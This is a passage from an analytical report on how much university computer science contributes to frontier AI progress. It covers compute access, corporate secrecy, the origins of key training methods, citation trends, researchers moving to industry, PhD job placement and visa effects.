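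The pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. According to the NSF, more than 25 private partners took part, and Government Executive lists Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. Some university researchers therefore get computing resources through a programme that relies partly on frontier developers and their suppliers. The NSF is also starting a programme of state and regional hubs, which may help universities that lack a large computer of their own.

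Federal support for shared computing is growing and becoming more permanent, but federal research grants have become less predictable, and universities have cut doctoral admissions partly for that reason. Extra computing helps less if there are fewer students to use it. Even if Congress fully funded the original NAIRR plan, its $2.6 billion over six years would be about a ninth of the cost of the Abilene site.

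### How secrecy keeps outsiders behind

University researchers could partly make up for their lack of computing power if companies published their methods. A group that knew exactly how a company had trained its model could look for weaknesses in the method and try improvements on a smaller version. But according to Stanford HAI, developers released no training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and fully open code for only four. As recently as 2020, about as many models had fully open code as had none. For several of the most expensive recent models, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed the number of parameters, the amount of training data or how long training took.

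Companies were less open even when they published. Besiroglu and colleagues looked at 94 NeurIPS papers from 2018 to 2021 that introduced new models. All-academic teams released their code 81 percent of the time, while the paper's statistical model implies a rate of about 49 percent for all-company teams. The sample is small, so the true gap could be considerably larger or smaller.

Training code matters because a finished model doesn't show which of its developers' many choices made it good. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a 2021 OpenAI model that connects images with text. Researchers initially credited much of its success to its training objective, which rewards the model for matching each image with the right caption. Later experiments that changed one thing at a time showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. The mistake lasted for years even though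 OpenAI had published a paper about the model. With less information, outsiders will presumably make such mistakes more often and take longer to correct them.

Secrecy also leads to duplicated work. A doctoral student may spend a year on a technique that a company team has already abandoned or already uses. This work adds to the department's AI share without speeding up progress at the frontier. Nobody outside the companies can tell how common this is.

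Many university researchers have responded by studying models that companies release. After Google released the language model BERT in 2018, the number of NeurIPS papers that studied or built on it rose from 20 in 2019 to 65 in 2021, about 3 percent of the conference's total. Companies therefore influence what universities work on by choosing what to release. In 2025, developers most often let outsiders use a model only through an online connection, as they did with 45 of the 95 notable models.

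### What a count of models leaves out

The evidence that companies train nearly all of the leading models is very strong, but it is much weaker evidence that they produce nearly all of the ideas. Counts of trained models mainly show who can pay for training. This is true almost by definition of Besiroglu and colleagues' figures for large models, because they selected models by the amount of compute used. If a doctoral student invented a method and companies used it in all 87 of their notable models, the count would still show 87 models for the companies and none for the student's university.

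Computing power also doesn't fully determine how good a model is. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, built Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, which has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Stanford HAI considers their results comparable on several benchmarks and attributes this to careful selection of training data. "Comparable" is a little generous, since Olmo 3 scores 78.1 percent and Grok 4 scores 92.7 percent in Stanford HAI's chart for AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics contest. The Allen Institute also has far more staff and money than an ordinary research group. Even so, Olmo's results suggest that good methods can make up for much of the gap in scale, and universities might be able to contribute such methods.

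Citations seem to favour universities. Companies wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024, and universities wrote more than any other type of organisation throughout. Companies came to dominate model building in the same years, so they more likely stopped publishing some of their best work than ran out of ideas. If so, citations now understate what companies contribute.

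A better test is to trace where the ideas in the leading models came from. Cottier and colleagues did this for the ten publicly documented language models with the most training compute as of June 2023. They took a list of important methods from a survey of the field, found the earliest paper on each, and recorded where its authors worked and which of the ten models used the method. Google, OpenAI and Meta were responsible for most of the methods. This is the best evidence that companies supply the ideas as well as the computers.

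The main weakness of the study by Cottier and colleagues is that it gives no separate total for universities, because they wanted to compare companies with one another. They also list layer normalization, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train, as a Google innovation, although the 2016 paper that introduced it had three authors, all at the University of Toronto, and only Geoffrey Hinton also worked at Google. Finally, they traced each method only to the paper that introduced it, not to the earlier research behind it, for which universities would probably get more credit.

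The count also stops in 2023 and covers only models whose developers had described their methods. Today's frontier developers disclose much less, so outsiders can't repeat the count for current models. University ideas may have become less important since then, or companies may be using them without saying so.

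## The view that university ideas still set the pace

Companies train nearly all the leading models, but many of the methods in those models came from universities. On this view, computing power mostly makes good ideas more effective, and a professor with a few students and a handful of chips can still come up with such ideas. Devoting more of university computer science to AI could then speed up progress even if no department trains a frontier model, because companies can use the methods that departments publish. The histories of individual methods support this view well, but the case is weaker when one counts all the methods in a modern model or tries to measure how much each one helped.

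### Five methods that began in universities

The most famous example is AlexNet, an image-recognition network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton built at the University of Toronto in 2012. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* describes training the network's 60 million parameters for five to six days on two GPUs with three gigabytes of memory each. The researchers entered AlexNet in a yearly contest based on ImageNet, where each program makes five guesses about what an image shows. All five of AlexNet's guesses were wrong for 15.3 percent of the images, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

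Most of the ingredients already existed. Sutskever, then a graduate student, believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, and in 2011 he persuaded his fellow student Krizhevsky to test this on ImageNet, according to the University of Toronto's *Neural network behind Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize to be preserved*. Krizhevsky then spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton expected results to improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Google, which had plenty of both, later bought the company they founded.

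Denoising diffusion is the method behind image generators such as OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen. A network learns to remove noise from images, and can then turn pure noise into a new picture one step at a time. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley proposed it in 2015, and a Berkeley team made it work well in 2020. The team used a machine about as powerful as eight GPUs, but it was in Google's cloud, so the university research relied partly on a company. OpenAI and Google scaled the method up within two years.

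FlashAttention (2022), from Stanford and the University at Buffalo, speeds up attention, the step in which a transformer compares each piece of a text with the others. Much of a GPU's time in this step normally goes to moving large tables between its slow and fast memory. FlashAttention splits the work into blocks small enough for the fast memory, so it produces the same result faster. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that the experiments took about 6 × 10^20 operations, on hardware equivalent to eight of Nvidia's A100 chips. Meta used the method in its open-weight model Llama 3, and engineers at Nvidia and Meta later helped adapt it to newer chips.

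Direct preference optimisation (2023), from Stanford, is a simpler way to train a language model to give answers that people prefer. Developers used to train a second model to predict people's ratings, then train the main model to score well on those predictions. The Stanford method drops the second model and trains the main model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The Stanford team tested it on models with up to about six billion parameters, and a year later Meta used it for versions of Llama 3 with up to 405 billion.

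PagedAttention (2023), from a team led by Berkeley researchers, makes trained models cheaper to run. A model stores intermediate results for all the text so far as it writes an answer. Earlier software set aside one large block of memory for each request and left much of it empty. PagedAttention allocates memory in small pages, as a computer's operating system does, so one GPU can serve more people at once. The team didn't have to train a model. It released the method in a free program, vLLM, and Nvidia built the same idea into its own software.

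All five were cheap to develop by company standards, and companies then applied them at a scale the inventors could not have afforded. But these are famous successes, and one can list equally impressive ones from companies.

### Ideas that began in companies

The transformer would top that list. Almost all of its inventors worked at Google, and every frontier language model descends from it. Cottier and colleagues identified 26 methods that large language models had adopted by 2023 and that had at least one author at a company. They credited 14 to Google, five to OpenAI and three to Meta. Google's include chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to work through a problem in steps. OpenAI's include instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. The count leaves out methods whose authors were all academics, such as Adam, a standard way to adjust a model's parameters during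 training.

Who gets the credit also depends on how far back one looks. Google's transformer relied on attention, which researchers in Montreal had introduced for translation in 2014. A mixture-of-experts model sends each piece of text to only a few specialised parts of its network. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) traces this idea to 1991 work by researchers at MIT and the University of Toronto. Google researchers made it work in large networks in 2017, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used it in its V3 model in 2024.

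Histories of AI that go back far enough will usually favour universities, because universities did most of the early research. These histories are good evidence that the university research of the 1980s and 1990s mattered for today's AI, but much weaker evidence about what an extra AI professor would contribute now.

The transformer also needed surprisingly little computing power. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original paper took about 4 × 10^19 operations, on a single machine with eight GPUs. Many university groups could have afforded that in 2017. Google's computing power therefore doesn't explain why the idea came from Google, though it helps explain how quickly the company could exploit it.

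### How much computing power new methods need

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asked whether governments could slow AI progress by limiting researchers' computing power, a question that also bears on what a small university group can do. He listed 36 methods that developers used in the initial, most expensive stage of training two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each method, he added up the operations in the original paper's experiments and noted the speed of the hardware. Because he counted only methods that developers had used in these models, his list avoids some of the bias in a list of famous papers.

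His table attributes seven of the methods to academics and 29 to companies.

| Academic method | Year | What it does | Operations in the original experiments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warp specialization | 2014 | Gives different parts of a GPU different jobs | Negligible |
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits text into common fragments of words | 9 × 10^18 |
| AdamW | 2017 | Improves on Adam | 1.8 × 10^19 |
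| RMSNorm | 2019 | Keeps the numbers inside a network at a stable size | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Speeds up attention | 6.2 × 10^20 |
| Context parallelism | 2023 | Spreads long texts over many chips | 9.7 × 10^20 |
| Annealing on high-quality data | 2024 | Saves the best data for the end of training | 1.3 × 10^23 |

Universities therefore supplied 19 percent of the methods, far below their share of papers. This figure is probably a little low because, as Barnett points out, developers tend to cite their own work. Five of the methods in DeepSeek-V3 came from DeepSeek itself, and without them the universities' share would be 23 percent. Each method also gets only one label, which hides joint work. For example, Barnett's table lists LLM.int8(), a way to run large models with less memory, under industry, though its lead author was a doctoral student at the University of Washington.

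The academic methods took less compute to develop, with a median of about 1.4 × 10^20 operations, compared with about 1.9 × 10^21 for the company methods. But many of the company methods also took little compute. Of all 36 methods, 21 took less than 2 × 10^21 operations, which four A100 chips could perform in roughly 18 days at full speed. Barnett calculates that about half of the methods would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s.

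Some methods need very few operations but a lot of hardware. Testing a new way of dividing a model among hundreds of chips may take only a few minutes, but it requires all of those chips at once. Context parallelism came from a university group using hardware about as fast as 400 H100s. Few academics have anything close to that, so this kind of work depends on a donation or a very good connection.

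The number of operations also grew about 2.5-fold a year among methods that needed more than negligible computing. If that continued, the median method of 2028 would take about 10^24 operations. Horizon, the largest US academic machine, would need about three days for that if all of it were used at 40 percent of full speed. American universities could run some projects of this size, but not one for every research group.

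These figures understate the resources that research takes, because papers seldom report failed experiments. They also leave out much of the later work needed to show that a method still helps in a very large model, which companies are best placed to do. But Barnett's list covers only the initial training of language models, so it omits direct preference optimisation, which developers use afterwards, as well as PagedAttention and most work on image generators. Universities might do better in a broader count.

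### Which methods made the most difference

A simple count of new methods gives the transformer the same weight as a minor software improvement. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much each method helped. They describe a new method's benefit as a function of the compute available. If the old method reaches a given level of performance with C operations, and the new one reaches it with C/f(C), then the gain is f(C). A method with f(C) = 2 at every scale halves the compute everyone needs. If f(C) rises with C, the method helps companies more than universities, because companies have more compute.

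Gundlach and colleagues, most of them at MIT, replaced the components of a small modern transformer one at a time with older versions and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same performance. Most components gave less than a twofold gain. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over an older design, but all the tested improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold improvement.

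Next they trained models of several sizes to compare the transformer with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the previous standard design for language models. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale.

Extending these trends to a typical large training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, gave a total gain of about 3,360-fold over the LSTM:

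- 352-fold from replacing the LSTM with an early transformer
- 3.7-fold from the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data
- 2.6-fold from all the other improvements they included

Since the gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the transformer and the Chinchilla rule make up 88 percent of the total. Google developed the transformer, and its DeepMind laboratory published the Chinchilla rule in 2022, after experiments that took about 10^23 operations by Barnett's estimate. This is probably the best evidence against the view that university ideas set the pace, because any university contributions to the initial training of language models would have to fall mostly within the remaining 12 percent.

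The 352-fold gain is a rough estimate. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the gain is extrapolated across several orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope could change it a lot. The analysis also stops in 2023 and leaves out the training that teaches models to reason at length.

More importantly for universities, it counts only savings in the number of operations, so it leaves out FlashAttention, which makes training faster and cheaper by performing roughly the same operations in less time. Sanderson and colleagues, at the University of Chicago, do count FlashAttention. They separate methods that help at any scale, such as FlashAttention and layer normalization, from those that help mainly at large scale, such as the transformer and the mixture of experts. In their tests on small language models, the methods in the first group together gave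 up to a 3.5-fold gain. Those in the second group made the smallest models worse but roughly matched the standard design as the models grew.

A student with a few GPUs might therefore try a method that would greatly improve a frontier model, see it fail in a small one and give up. Small groups could partly avoid this by testing a method at several model sizes and checking whether the results improve with scale, as Gundlach and colleagues did with the transformer. But such tests can mislead even a company with plenty of computing power. The Chinchilla rule corrected an earlier one from OpenAI, which was wrong partly because OpenAI had derived it from models that were too small.

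A method whose benefits grow with scale does more for companies than for the university that invents it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a decade of better methods may have brought only about a 20-fold gain at 10^16 operations, less than the improvement in hardware over the same period.

### What publications and citations show

Universities look much stronger in the publication record. They produced 68.1 percent of AI publications in 2024, while companies produced 11.5 percent, according to Stanford HAI. The number of company papers among the 100 most cited fell to six that year, from 17 in 2021 and 19 in 2022. These figures could mean that university ideas have become more influential, or that companies have stopped publishing their best ones.

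The count of six probably leaves out papers that companies wrote jointly with universities. Google alone had authors on seven of the top 100 papers of 2024, so at least one of those must be in another category. Some of the decline could therefore reflect a shift towards joint papers. Recent papers are also still gaining citations, and a few papers can noticeably change the counts in a list of 100. But the fall from 19 to six is probably too large to be due to chance alone.

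It also reverses an older pattern. In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) studied AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020. Among papers published in 2015, company teams' papers were 74 percent more likely than university teams' papers to be in the most-cited tenth. Company teams also tended to cite other company teams, while university researchers cited both groups more evenly. This citation pattern fits poorly with the view that companies mainly build on university ideas, though researchers can use a method without citing its source.

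Academics supplied four of the ten methods on Barnett's list that date from before 2020, but only three of the 26 since then. If university ideas had become more influential, one would expect to find more of them in recent models. The numbers are small, and developers' habit of citing themselves probably exaggerates the decline. Even so, the decline and the growing secrecy about training methods suggest that companies are more likely to be holding back good work than to have been overtaken by universities.

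Universities seem to produce more unusual ideas. Liang and colleagues measured how often other papers cite the same combinations of sources, on the theory that an odd combination suggests a new idea. By this measure, the median university paper of 2020 was 2.8 times as unusual as the median company paper. Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia*, which covers 17,783 papers and 25,305 US patents on language processing from 2000 to 2022. They extracted the methods, tools, datasets and performance measures that each document mentioned, and used a language model to estimate how closely related these were in meaning. Documents that combined distantly related items counted as more novel, and universities scored higher, especially in patents.

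Neither study shows that the unusual ideas were any good. A paper that combines two unrelated methods for no good reason would also score well. *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues, 2023) came closer to measuring influence by tracking how phrases spread from one paper's abstract to those of papers that cite it. If a phrase appears in 20 percent of the papers that cite earlier work containing it, but in only 0.1 percent of other papers, it is 200 times as common in the citing papers, which suggests that researchers picked it up from the work they cited. The study's score also takes into account how common the phrase is.

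The most contagious ideas came about equally from big technology companies' papers, university papers and joint papers. This suggests that universities are still an important source of ideas that other researchers take up. But universities publish far more papers than the big companies do, so the average big-company paper spread more of these ideas.

### Whether companies would have found the same ideas anyway

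A university method speeds up progress only by the extra time companies would have taken to find it. If Nvidia would have invented FlashAttention six months after Stanford did, then Stanford's contribution to the pace of AI was six months' use of faster attention. That could still be worth a great deal of money, but much less than the method's whole value.

FlashAttention is a good test because a company came close to developing something similar. In December 2021, five months before the Stanford paper appeared, two Google researchers published a way to compute attention with far less memory. Barnett lists both methods among those used in Llama 3. The Google method mainly saved memory, while FlashAttention also made attention much faster, so the Stanford team added something important. But since Google was already working on the problem, companies probably wouldn't have gone without fast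 attention for many years.

AlexNet probably made a bigger difference. Few machine-learning researchers used neural networks before it, according to the University of Toronto, so companies had little reason to invest in them. The closest competitors may also have been academics. Krizhevsky and colleagues compare part of their design with an earlier network by Dan Cireşan, who was at a Swiss research institute. If the Toronto group hadn't succeeded, another academic group might well have done so within a few years.

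These two cases suggest that universities contribute most when companies are not yet interested in a problem. Far more company researchers now work on language models than people worked on neural networks in 2011, so a university improvement to the transformer is more likely to duplicate something a company already has or will soon find.

Duplicated work can still be useful. If a student publishes a method that OpenAI already uses in secret, OpenAI gains nothing, but its competitors and the developers of open-weight models can use it too. University research may therefore do more to help other developers catch up than to advance the frontier. It could still speed up frontier progress indirectly if closer competition pushes the leading companies to move faster.

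## The view that universities matter through the people they train

On this view, a department contributes to AI progress mainly by supplying companies with researchers such as Krizhevsky and Sutskever, the students who built AlexNet with Hinton. Both went with him to Google in 2013, and in 2016 OpenAI paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million.

Each professor trains fairly few PhDs, and training them takes years. The median computing department awarded about 0.45 doctorates per tenure-track professor in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association. At that rate, ten extra AI professors would produce four or five new PhDs a year, about three of whom would go to companies. A doctorate takes five or six years, so professors who started in 2026 would see few of their own students graduate before 2032.

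The view also depends on doctoral training making people better at AI research. If departments mostly select people who would have done well anyway, a doctorate keeps them away from company laboratories for five or six years, which could even slow progress at the frontier.

Another worry is that companies hire professors as well as students, leaving fewer people to train the next generation. Frazier (2026) adds in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what these companies build.

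### The move from universities to companies

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed data on where AI researchers work. It 
links researchers who had published papers to US Census Bureau records of jobs and earnings, and follows 42,000 AI researchers between 2001 and 2021. The Census records still cover researchers who join a company and stop publishing, whom studies based only on publications tend to lose.

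The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019. The share doing AI research at technology companies must be well below 68 percent, because "AI researcher" and "industry" are both broad categories here. People count as AI researchers from their first paper onwards if they have published more in AI than in any other field, even if they now write ordinary software. Industry means any employer outside higher education, including hospitals, which attract many of the older researchers who leave universities. Industry's share of AI papers rose much less, from 27 to 32 percent.

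Pay is an obvious reason to leave universities. After adjusting for inflation, the threshold for the top 1 percent of earners among AI researchers rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021 in industry, and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. The gap grew about fivefold, to roughly $1.5 million, and these figures leave out unexercised stock options and capital gains. Most people who move gain far less. On average, a move to industry raised earnings by 63 percent relative to a move between universities.

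The share of academic AI researchers who moved to industry each year also rose, from 2.2 to 3.4 percent. Among those under 40, it rose from about 4.4 percent in 2010 to 6.6 percent in 2021. About 70 percent of those who left stayed in industry over the next five years.

After 2017, the increase among younger researchers came from moves to firms that were at least 20 years old and had at least 1,000 employees. Akcigit and colleagues connect this with the transformer, which large companies had the data and computers to exploit. But Google turned 20 in 2018, so part of the change may just reflect Google crossing the age threshold.

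To find out how moving affects research, they compared people who left for industry with people who moved from one university job to another. The two groups were of the same age, worked in the same field and changed jobs in the same year. This is fairer than a comparison with professors who stayed put, because people who change jobs may differ from those who don't. Three years after the move, and relative to the university movers:

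- People who went to industry published about 65 percent fewer papers a year.
- Their chance of publishing anything in a given year was 30 percentage points lower, a drop of about a third.
- They obtained about 530 percent more patents a year.

Few academics have patents, so a large proportional increase is still small in absolute terms. The chance of getting at least one in a year rose by six percentage points, from roughly 4 percent to roughly 10 percent.

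Before the move, the two groups' output had followed similar trends, which makes it more likely that the move caused the change. But researchers choose when to leave, and one who has grown tired of writing papers may be especially likely to accept a company's offer.

The effect of the missing papers on the pace of AI is unclear, because a researcher who stops publishing may be doing the same work inside a company, with much more computing power. That would help the company and hurt everyone who would have read the papers.

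The share of academic AI researchers with more than one job rose from 9.9 percent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 percent in 2017–2021. The true share is probably higher because the records omit most consulting work.

### How companies find researchers

Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, used a larger and more international sample. They matched about 150,000 people who had written computer science conference papers with the education and job histories on their online professional profiles.

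Three years after finishing their PhDs, 61 percent of the class of 2005 were working in academia, compared with 47 percent of the class of 2020. The share in tenure-track jobs fell from 26 to 15 percent, while the share at six big technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) rose from 5 to 11 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the six, so the study probably understates recent moves to frontier developers.

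PhD graduates with more AI papers were more likely to start at one of the six companies. Each additional paper was associated with a 0.7-percentage-point higher chance, an increase of about 9 percent relative to the average. This doesn't prove the papers led to the jobs, since students who want to work at Google may be more likely to choose AI.

To separate these explanations, Miserocchi and colleagues used data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference. Since 2017 it has published all its submissions, including rejected ones, with the referees' scores and the final decisions. Referees score each paper from 1 to 10, and an editor then decides. The conference accepts most papers that average above 6.5 and rejects most that average below 5. Between those scores, the decision depends a lot on which editor a paper happens to get. In 2014, NeurIPS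 tested how much luck matters by having some papers reviewed twice, and 60 percent of the papers accepted the first time were rejected the second time.

This luck creates something like an experiment. Among students whose papers score about 6, the editor accepts some papers and rejects others. If the students whose papers were accepted join Google more often, acceptance itself is a likely cause, since the papers were about equally good.

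Accepted authors differ from rejected ones in other ways, so Miserocchi and colleagues gave more weight to the rejected authors who most resembled accepted ones. They estimated each author's probability of acceptance, p, from the referees' scores and the author's age, education, publications, job history and other characteristics, and gave each rejected author a weight of p/(1 − p). A rejected author with an 80 percent chance of acceptance counts as four people, and one with a 20 percent chance counts as a quarter of a person. The weights made the two groups match, on average, on all these characteristics.

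They then measured how much each group's employment changed after the conference, which removes any difference between the groups that stays constant over time. The sample was about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020, minus those already at one of the six companies.

| Group | Effect of acceptance on the chance of working at one of the six companies |
| --- | --- |
| All authors, after one year | +2.9 percentage points |
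| All authors, after two to three years | +4.5 to +6.7 points |
| Students and postdocs, after three years | +9.4 points |
| Other academics, over three years | About +2 points |

These effects are large, since only about 4 or 5 percent of rejected authors made such a move. They also differed by sex. Among students and postdocs, acceptance made men more likely to join the big companies and women about seven percentage points more likely to hold a tenure-track job one to two years later. The estimates for women are less certain because the sample included only 728 women, compared with 2,354 men.

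A causal reading is reasonable, but slightly better work among the accepted papers could explain some of the effect. Editors read the reviews and may choose the better of two papers with similar scores. Even after the weighting, accepted papers scored 0.38 points higher on average than rejected ones.

However, having a paper accepted doesn't teach its author anything. The result shows that companies use academic publications to find talented people, but it provides little evidence about whether universities made them talented. Publishing AI papers also predicted moves to the six companies among people without a PhD, so the degree itself is not essential. These findings fit a weaker version of the view, in which a department with more AI students mainly gives companies more people to choose from and better evidence about who is good.

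Miserocchi and colleagues also looked at what people published after changing jobs. They compared those who joined the six companies with those who took tenure-track jobs, but this comparison did not use the conference's near-random decisions. Five years after the move, the company group's total output had fallen by about 57 percent relative to the tenure-track group's, and its AI output by about 46 percent. The fall in total output is close to the 65 percent in the Census data, which is reassuring because the two studies used different records and comparison groups.

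From these figures, Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that the world loses about 1,050 public AI papers a year, along with 1,978 in other areas of computer science. They treat these numbers as rough, because people may publish more than usual just before they apply to companies. The people who joined companies also became relatively more likely to write very highly cited AI papers, so a count of missing papers probably exaggerates the loss of important ideas.

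### Where new PhDs take jobs

More recent data seem to point the other way. Stanford HAI reports that new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada took these jobs:

| Year | Companies | Universities | Government | Company share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% |
| 2021 | 195 | 84 | 2 | 69% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% |

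The total rose from 362 in 2022 to 442 in 2024. Stanford HAI attributes all of the growth to universities, which is a slight exaggeration, since universities took 66 of the additional 80 graduates, companies eight and government six. Stanford HAI also argues that the figures challenge the idea of a "brain drain" of AI experts from universities to companies.

The measured fall in companies' share of new AI PhDs depends heavily on the starting year. Companies hired 85 more of them in 2022 than in 2021, while universities hired slightly fewer. With 2021 as the starting year instead of 2022, companies' share fell by only four points, and the number they hired grew by almost half.

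The latest CRA survey suggests that the shift towards universities was at least partly temporary, though it covers PhDs in all areas of computing and so is only indirect evidence about AI. In departments that reported every year, the share of US graduates with known jobs who went to universities fell from 40.1 percent in 2024 to 33.1 percent in 2025. The share who went to industry rose from 54.8 to 61.4 percent, close to its 2020 level.

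These figures omit graduates whose jobs were unknown, who made up 578 of the 2,093 new PhDs across all the US departments that replied in 2025. Industry's true share could be between 45 and 72 percent, depending on where those people went. A seven-point change in one year could therefore partly reflect which graduates the departments traced.

Counting first jobs also overstates how many people stay in universities for good. Many new PhDs take postdoctoral posts, which last a few years, and some then move to companies. Some of the 145 AI graduates who went to universities in 2024 may already have left.

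The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of the brain drain account. Over two decades, AI researchers have clearly shifted towards companies, and the best-paid jobs are increasingly there. But universities are not running out of new AI PhDs, since they hired nearly twice as many in 2024 as in 2022. Stanford HAI's figures do not cover experienced professors, who are harder to replace.

### What happens when professors leave

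The main study of what happens to students when AI professors leave is Gofman and Jin's *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024). They identified 211 AI professors who left North American universities, fully or partly, between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took company jobs and 62 founded startups. Gofman and Jin then looked at 504 people who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018 and later founded AI companies.

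When a university lost more tenured AI professors, fewer of its later students founded AI companies. A one-standard-deviation increase in departures four to six years before a class graduated was associated with nearly 5 percent fewer founders. Those who did start companies raised about 20 percent ($1.66 million) less early funding. Departures one to three years before graduation had no significant effect.

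Gofman and Jin think the students simply learned less about AI. A doctoral student whose professor leaves five or six years before graduation never gets to study with that professor, while one whose professor leaves later has already learned something. They also tested several other explanations:

- The best students might have gone elsewhere, but universities that lost professors attracted as many winners of prestigious AI fellowships as before.
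- Students might have lost their professors' contacts with local investors, but the effect was no larger for startups in the university's own city.
- The university might have been declining in general, but its students founded as many other information-technology companies as before.

The timing fits doctoral students better than master's students, who usually study for about two years. A professor who leaves three years before a master's student graduates is also gone before that student arrives, so those departures should matter too. Founding a company is also a rather indirect measure of research skill. Still, this is some of the better evidence that AI professors pass on knowledge students can't easily get elsewhere.

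Professors seem to be leaving universities faster now. *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese news article by 张 from July 2026, relays The Information's report that Meta had hired Sanmi Koyejo from Stanford and Bo Li from the University of Illinois that month. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said departures had risen sharply that year. Ideally, professors would spend time at a company and bring what they learned back to their students, but he expected most colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there.

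Another Chinese article, 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), cites The Atlantic's rough count of at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies. The professors probably come from several disciplines, since these companies also recruit physicists and mathematicians.

Suppose 80 AI professors left US departments for companies at once and nobody replaced them. If each would have trained 0.45 PhDs a year, the country would eventually produce 36 fewer PhDs a year, about 22 of whom would have gone to companies. The shortage would begin only after five or six years, because the professors' current students could finish with other supervisors. It would take almost four more years for the companies' missing PhD hires to equal the 80 professors they had gained.

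So hiring professors away from universities could speed up frontier AI research for most of a decade before slowing it. An individual company has even less reason to hold back, because all its rivals would share the later shortage of trained researchers.

### Students from abroad

US visa policy may affect the supply of researchers more than the loss of professors does. At least 64 percent of the new computer science doctoral students in the 2025 survey were nonresidents, which for US departments means people without US citizenship or permanent residence. Most foreign students appear to stay after they graduate. According to the CRA, 93 percent of 2025 computing PhD graduates from US universities took their first job in the United States, counting only those whose location was known. The real figure may be lower, because the locations of 621 of the 2,093 graduates were unknown, and departments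 probably find it harder to trace people who leave the country.

US companies depend heavily on this supply. Akcigit and colleagues tracked AI researchers in industry between 2011 and 2021 and found that only 45 percent were born in the United States, down from 51 percent in the previous decade. Nineteen percent were born in China and 10 percent in India.

Stanford HAI expects the number of foreign graduates to fall because the government has revoked student visas and discouraged international students. If visa problems kept out a quarter of the nonresidents who would have enrolled, and departments left those places empty, the entering class would be about 16 percent smaller. Companies would not notice until around 2031. Departments could fill some of the places from the many domestic applicants, but they would have to accept people they now turn down.

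The survey can't show how much of the 2025 fall in new enrolment came from visas. Experienced researchers are also moving to the United States less often. *‘Sharp’ Fall in Research Mobility Between E.U., U.S. and China* (Asaf, 2026) cites a European Commission report which found that 45 percent fewer researchers in all fields moved there from the European Union in 2025 than in 2023. For the first time, more Chinese researchers were choosing Europe than the United States.

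Fewer students in the United States doesn't necessarily mean fewer AI researchers in the world. DeepSeek shows that a strong Chinese laboratory may need little from American universities. The Hoover Institution (2026) studied the 356 researchers credited on the company's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose affiliations it could trace, 145 had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, and only 80 had ever had a US affiliation.

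Zegart and Johnston's earlier study of the first five DeepSeek papers, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, found that 63 percent of the contributors with US ties had spent just one year in the country.

The 80 researchers with US affiliations were nevertheless the most cited group, with an average of 4,108 citations each. Most of them now work in China, which the Hoover Institution takes as a sign that the United States is failing to keep the people it trains. This is weak evidence, because a sample drawn from a Chinese company's papers will mostly contain people who chose to work in China. The survey of US graduates, which doesn't select people by their later employer, suggests that most stay in the United States.

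DeepSeek is still good evidence that Chinese universities can train researchers for work near the frontier. A student who can't get a US visa may therefore end up doing similar work in China or Europe. In that case, visa restrictions would do less to slow AI progress overall than to change which country's companies benefit from that work.

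## The view that crowding into AI narrows research

On this view, devoting more of computer science to AI can eventually slow progress, because it leaves too few people looking for major new ideas. If a university hires ten more AI professors and all ten try to improve the transformer, they will publish many papers but may discover little, because so many others are working on the same problem. If a few of them worked on less popular methods instead, one might find something better than the transformer.

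There is good evidence that AI researchers have crowded into a few methods, but much less evidence that crowding has slowed AI down.

### When it pays to spread out

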